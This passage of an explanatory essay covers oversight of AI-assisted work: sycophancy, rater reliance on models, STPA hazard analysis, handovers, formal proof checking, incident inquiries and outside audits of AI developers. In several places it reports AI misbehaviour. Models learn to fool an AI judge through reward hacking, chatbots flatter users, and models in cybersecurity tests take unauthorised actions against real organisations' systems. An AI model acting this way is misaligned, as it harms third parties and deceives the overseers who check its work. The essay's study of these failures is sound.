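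The help moved people's answers towards the model's, so they missed many errors they would otherwise have corrected. The smaller questions had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but people were right on only 21.8% of the questions that Gemini got wrong, down from 36.2%. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, leaving raters little to work out. These comparisons are observational, and differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the drop.

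Software that chose between the person's answer and the model's averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources, even with the best rule for each of 260 combinations of method and data. This conflicts with the earlier finding that weighting judgements by confidence improves team performance. Here, neither people's agreement with one another nor the models' stated confidence was a very good sign of who was right.

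Shi and colleagues suggest giving raters evidence without the model's verdict. They cite a 2026 study by Rishub Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the AI's conclusion. They also suggest asking for the rater's judgement first, and testing any new method on answers where the model is confident and wrong. A company that measures only average accuracy could easily adopt a tool that makes its reviewers worse at finding the model's mistakes.

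### Training the model to disagree

All these measures require something of the user. Training could instead make the chatbot less agreeable from the start. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned models on claims with known answers, each paired with a user's opinion that was randomly right or wrong. Because the opinion didn't predict the answer, the models learned to rely on it less.

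Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies. In the earlier example, where a one-point advantage for agreement doubled its share of replies from 20% to about 40%, the penalty gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(1 − penalty)

The odds before training are 1 to 4, a share of 20%. A penalty of one point keeps the share there, and a penalty of about 1.8 points lowers it to 10%. It is hard to know when to apply the penalty, and if the developer penalises all agreement, the chatbot will start to contradict users who are right.

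Models have improved on direct tests of sycophancy. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. But the later GPT-5.1 did little to correct people's guesses in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle. A chatbot can score well on tests for flattery and still mostly show people examples that fit their guesses.

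Debate may also help during training. When a model learns from an AI judge's ratings, it can learn to fool the judge, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's accuracy eventually collapsed under ordinary AI ratings, but stayed near its peak when models trained by arguing against each other. The tasks had checkable answers, and it is unclear whether the result carries over to questions without them, where overclaims are harder to detect.

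### New evidence or the same opinions

The measures differ in whether they give the person anything new to reason from.

| Measure | Does it bring in new evidence? |
|---|---|
| Answering first | No, though it preserves what the person already knew |
| Appointed dissent | Only if the dissenter goes and looks for some |
| Fresh, blinded review | Partly, if the reviewer knows different things or makes different mistakes |
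| Debate or critique | Yes, if it produces a source or test that the judge can check |
| Help for raters | Yes if it shows evidence, no if it only suggests answers |
| Less sycophantic training | Yes, if it changes which examples and sources the user sees |

Someone who writes down a correct doubt before opening a chatbot is more likely to keep it. But if everyone started from the same mistaken source, they can answer before consulting the chatbot, vote and debate, and still miss the mistake.

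New evidence can help people find the right answer without anyone arguing with them. In the number puzzle, people who got sequences from a random list found the rule about five times as often as those who got sequences chosen by GPT-5.1.

For a working document, a single independent critique probably gives the most benefit for the effort, provided that the critic also receives the underlying material. A critic who read only the short back-pain abstract might have questioned the word "safe", but would have needed the long abstract to notice that the age limit was missing.

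## Which oversight arrangements catch errors that no participant owns?

A critic who has both versions of the back-pain abstract can spot the missing age limit, but others have to supply those versions and act on the critic's reply. Safety engineers face a similar difficulty, because people and machines can cause an accident together even when each does what it was supposed to do.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

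Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and used it as the basis for a method of finding hazards called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Older methods assume that an accident begins when a part fails, so analysts estimate how likely each part is to fail and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas accept in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that this approach suited simpler machines. But it works only if each part behaves the same way on its own as it does in the whole system, which a company also assumes when it tests its AI and its staff separately.

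One of the handbook's examples involves car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries and the device worked as designed, but the crossing moved the parked rental cars and so disabled them. Nobody could drive them off at the port, and the ferries were stuck there until enough tow trucks arrived.

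STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and gets feedback about it. According to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, accidents often occur when the controller's picture of the process, its "process model", is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software was written to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs registered a landing. Engineers expected the sensors to also give false signals as the legs unfolded, but left this out of the software's requirements. The software mistook a false signal for a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

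Improving the feedback operators get can also work better than trying to improve the operators. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this, so the pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The university could have blamed the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but Leveson and Thomas recommend correcting the software.

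An STPA analysis has four steps, which Thomas (2020) lays out in a diagram:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who acts on what and which feedback comes back.
3. Identify the control actions that would be unsafe.
4. Work out scenarios in which someone would take such an action, or in which a safe action would fail.

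Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same routes to an accident and many more, at much lower cost. They are describing their own method, and the comparisons measure how many hazards analysts find, not how many accidents the method prevents. Applying STPA to a research claim is reasonable, but any confidence in it rests on evidence from engineering.

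### Following one claim to its release

Suppose the back-pain authors' institute has a press officer who announces the paper. The loss to prevent is harm to patients who follow advice the evidence doesn't support. The hazard is the release of any claim worded more broadly than its evidence supports. The system includes the researcher, the model, the co-author and the press officer, but not the clinics, which the institute can't control.

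| Who acts | Control action | Feedback they need | Feedback they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Tells the model to shorten the abstract | Every limit and hedge that the model removed | The short abstract |
| Researcher | Asks the co-author to approve it | What the co-author compared it with | "Approved" |
| Co-author | Approves it | The long abstract and the patients' ages | The short abstract and the analysis |
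| Researcher | Clears the paper for announcement | The draft announcement | Nothing |
| Press officer | Releases the announcement | Confirmation that someone compared the final wording with the evidence | Two authors' names |

For the third step, *Applying Systems Thinking* lists four ways in which a control action can be hazardous. All four could occur here:

- Nobody takes a necessary action. No one asks for a comparison of the two abstracts.
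- Somebody takes an unsafe action. The press officer releases a claim that goes beyond the evidence.
- The timing is wrong. A correction reaches the clinics after they have started the programme.
- An action ends too soon or lasts too long. The researcher checks the figures and stops before considering which patients they describe.

The fourth step is to explain why a sensible press officer would release the claim. The researcher takes "approved" to cover the whole abstract. The co-author assumes that the researcher, who knows the patients, has made sure the abstract describes them correctly. The press officer sees two authors and assumes that between them they have checked everything. Each belief is reasonable but false. Like the signal from the lander's legs, "approved" looks exactly like the message people were waiting for.

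The lawyers in Lacey v. State Farm made the same kind of assumption about their citations. A third author who also checked the figures would not have helped with the abstract, and might have made the other two less careful. Even if three people each catch 95% of the errors they look for, they will still miss an error that none of them is looking for.

### Making each handover somebody's job

The example suggests how to supply the task, the information and the authority that are missing when an error is unowned.

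Every handover needs a named owner with a specific task. "Check the abstract" is too vague, since both authors did check it. "Compare the short version with the long one, line by line, and list what is missing" is specific enough to show whether somebody has done it. The handover from the model to the researcher also needs an owner, which must be a person or an organisation that can answer for the result. Ahmed and colleagues use the term "authority confusion" for cases where nobody is sure whether the human or the AI decides. They warn that people whose only job is to click a button lose track of what is going on, so naming an owner can be worthless if the owner has no specific task.

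Hospitals provide the best evidence that better handovers prevent errors. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on nine children's hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over patients with a written summary and to give the information in a standard order. The receiving doctor had to repeat the main points back. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and handovers took about as long as before. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Doctors who receive a patient can also look at the patient, whereas a press officer who receives an abstract usually has no access to the data.

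That is why the owner also needs a record linking each claim to its evidence. For the short abstract, it could look like this:

| Words in the abstract | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| "effective" | Participants had less pain after eight weeks | Nothing is known about later pain |
| "safe" | None of the 200 participants was injured | A low injury rate could have gone unseen |
| "adults with back pain" | The list of participants | All were under 65 |

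The third row would have exposed the error, and the second row raises a question that neither author had asked. If the programme injures each participant with probability p, the chance that 200 people finish it without an injury is

(1 − p)²⁰⁰

The chance of seeing no injuries among 200 participants falls to 5% when p, the risk of injury per participant, is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. So a trial of this size with no injuries is still compatible with a risk of about 1 in 67, even for people under 65. "No injuries among 200 participants" is therefore a more accurate description than "safe".

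If each entry takes five minutes, a record takes half an hour for an abstract with six claims and more than eight hours for a full paper with a hundred. It makes sense for most groups to keep such records only for claims that many people will read or act on. An AI can draft the entries, but it may attach the wrong evidence to a claim or overstate what the evidence shows, so the owner still has to check the source.

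Finally, someone must have the authority to stop the release. If the press officer can only ask questions, a hurried author can ignore them. The simplest rule is that nothing goes out until the record is complete. This will sometimes delay good work. If 10 of 100 announcements contain an overclaim, and the press officer stops 80% of those and 5% of the rest, that means stopping, on average, 8 overclaims and 4.5 sound announcements, so about a third of the delays are unnecessary. Those delays are worth accepting if the claim concerns a treatment, but perhaps not for a blog post.

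These arrangements can fail completely when only partly in place. According to Steven Adler, OpenAI had the tools to detect the problem in Allan Brooks's case but had not assigned anyone to act on it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can take over part of the owner's job. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how confident they were or how many colleagues agreed with them.

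Checking a result directly matters most when people could not have supervised the work that produced it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the answer in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer checked the proof, so nobody had to decide which agents to trust.

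But the program checks the formal statement, not the announcement that the public reads. Here the words "when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid" limit the claim, much as the patients' age does. The mathematician Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem allows such a force, so OpenAI could fairly call this a solution. But anyone who wrote in September that the equations can break down without an outside force would have claimed more than the proof showed. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of that stronger result in November. Neither proof means that real water can reach infinite speed, because the equations are only a model of water.

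A mistake in a definition can cause the same trouble and be harder to notice. If someone writing a formal proof defines "smooth" wrongly, the program may approve a correct proof of a different theorem. Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in ordinary language. The statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so a named person can realistically check them.

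The program also can't check whether a result is new. A formal version of Kevin Barreto's proof of Erdős Problem 333 could have passed, although the problem was already solved. It can't determine who deserves credit either. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies seeing.

Most claims aren't theorems. A computer can recalculate the figures in the back-pain paper, but it can't prove that an exercise programme is safe for people who never tried it.

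### Causes before blame

The people who know most about an error are often the ones who might be blamed for it. Aviation has dealt with this by separating the search for causes from the question of fault. Under Annex 13, the international rules for accident investigation, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, claimants can't use the official investigators' accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Pilots and others can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty.

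This doesn't abolish blame. After the crash of Air France Flight 447, investigators published the technical causes, and the courts dealt separately with the charges against Air France and Airbus. Protecting people who report their mistakes can let some careless people off lightly, so the protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations.

Flying has become much safer since this system of investigations began. Engines, training and automation also improved in that time, so nobody can say how much of the gain in safety is due to the investigations.

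The closest counterparts for AI are inquiries by the companies and institutes involved. In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In STPA's terms, the models had a false process model.

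Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for such incidents. It first used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Preparing for outside review therefore helped to find an error before the reviewer had read anything, because somebody now had the job of assembling the evidence.

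Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring but not strong evidence that no serious incidents were missed, because a search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Claude was also judging the behaviour of other Claude models, so it may have overlooked the same things they did.

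A company that investigates itself also has a reason to prefer some causes over others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration was certainly a cause, but it explains only how the models reached the internet, not why they acted as they did once there.

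Having two sets of investigators can reduce this problem. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, another model, Claude Mythos 5, took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published a report in August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. Readers could compare accounts from parties with different reasons to be embarrassed, since the institute had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic had built the model. However, these inquiries depended largely on what the organisations chose to examine and publish, whereas aviation investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence.

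### Reviewing a company's argument from outside

Some developers publish risk reports arguing that their models are safe enough. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims it did not intend) was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

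Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

So a conclusion can be an overclaim even if it is true. This becomes a practical problem with the next model. If low ability keeps the risk down, the conclusion may become false as abilities grow, while the argument in the report would look much the same.

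Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

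METR's reviews have also caught smaller errors. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the part of an earlier risk report about AI automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed people on how they used the model, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". Readers could not have noticed this error because the summary did not show that an answer was missing. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone.

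METR has had much more access since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and the team used it to review the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

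Giving a reviewer deeper access makes the review harder for others to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and say that redactions affected the evidence for them. Outsiders therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contained.

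These reviews show that outsiders can find errors and weak arguments that a company's own staff let through, though none shows that outside assessment makes AI systems safer.

### When the auditor shares the error

More companies will soon have outside reviewers. On 3 December 2026, after a meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force, the White House announced deadlines for six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. By the same date, they are to announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to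 have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by then.

The internal team could become the named owner that has often been missing, but the rest is less certain. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments gives an auditor the power to delay a model's release.

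Each company will also hire its own auditor, and there is good evidence from another industry that this affects what auditors report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported a two-year experiment there. Auditors under the usual system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

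An AI auditor's job is harder because no instrument measures misalignment the way instruments measure smoke. But assigning auditors independently and repeating some of their work don't require such an instrument.

Social ties, like financial ones, can weaken an auditor. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with connections like these might have to step aside. METR's blunt verdict in October is some evidence that these ties haven't compromised its judgement. The point about authority is harder to answer, since METR can publish a criticism but can't make Anthropic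 act on it.

An independent and honest auditor can still share the company's mistake. An auditor who works only from the company's report can find contradictions in it, but may never learn of an incident that the report leaves out. An auditor who uses the company's model to read the transcripts may miss what the model misses. Once the auditor has signed off, the company's staff may also check less carefully because they assume the auditor has already checked.

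Auditors can limit the first two problems by choosing their own samples from the raw records and by using people and models that make different mistakes. A company or regulator can also test the auditor by planting errors. Suppose it hides 20 overclaims in the material, and the auditor finds 14 of them (70%) along with 7 real ones. If real overclaims are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 7 / 0.7 = 10 real ones, and the auditor missed about three. But planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, as they were in the failure-attribution benchmarks, so the auditor may well have missed more.
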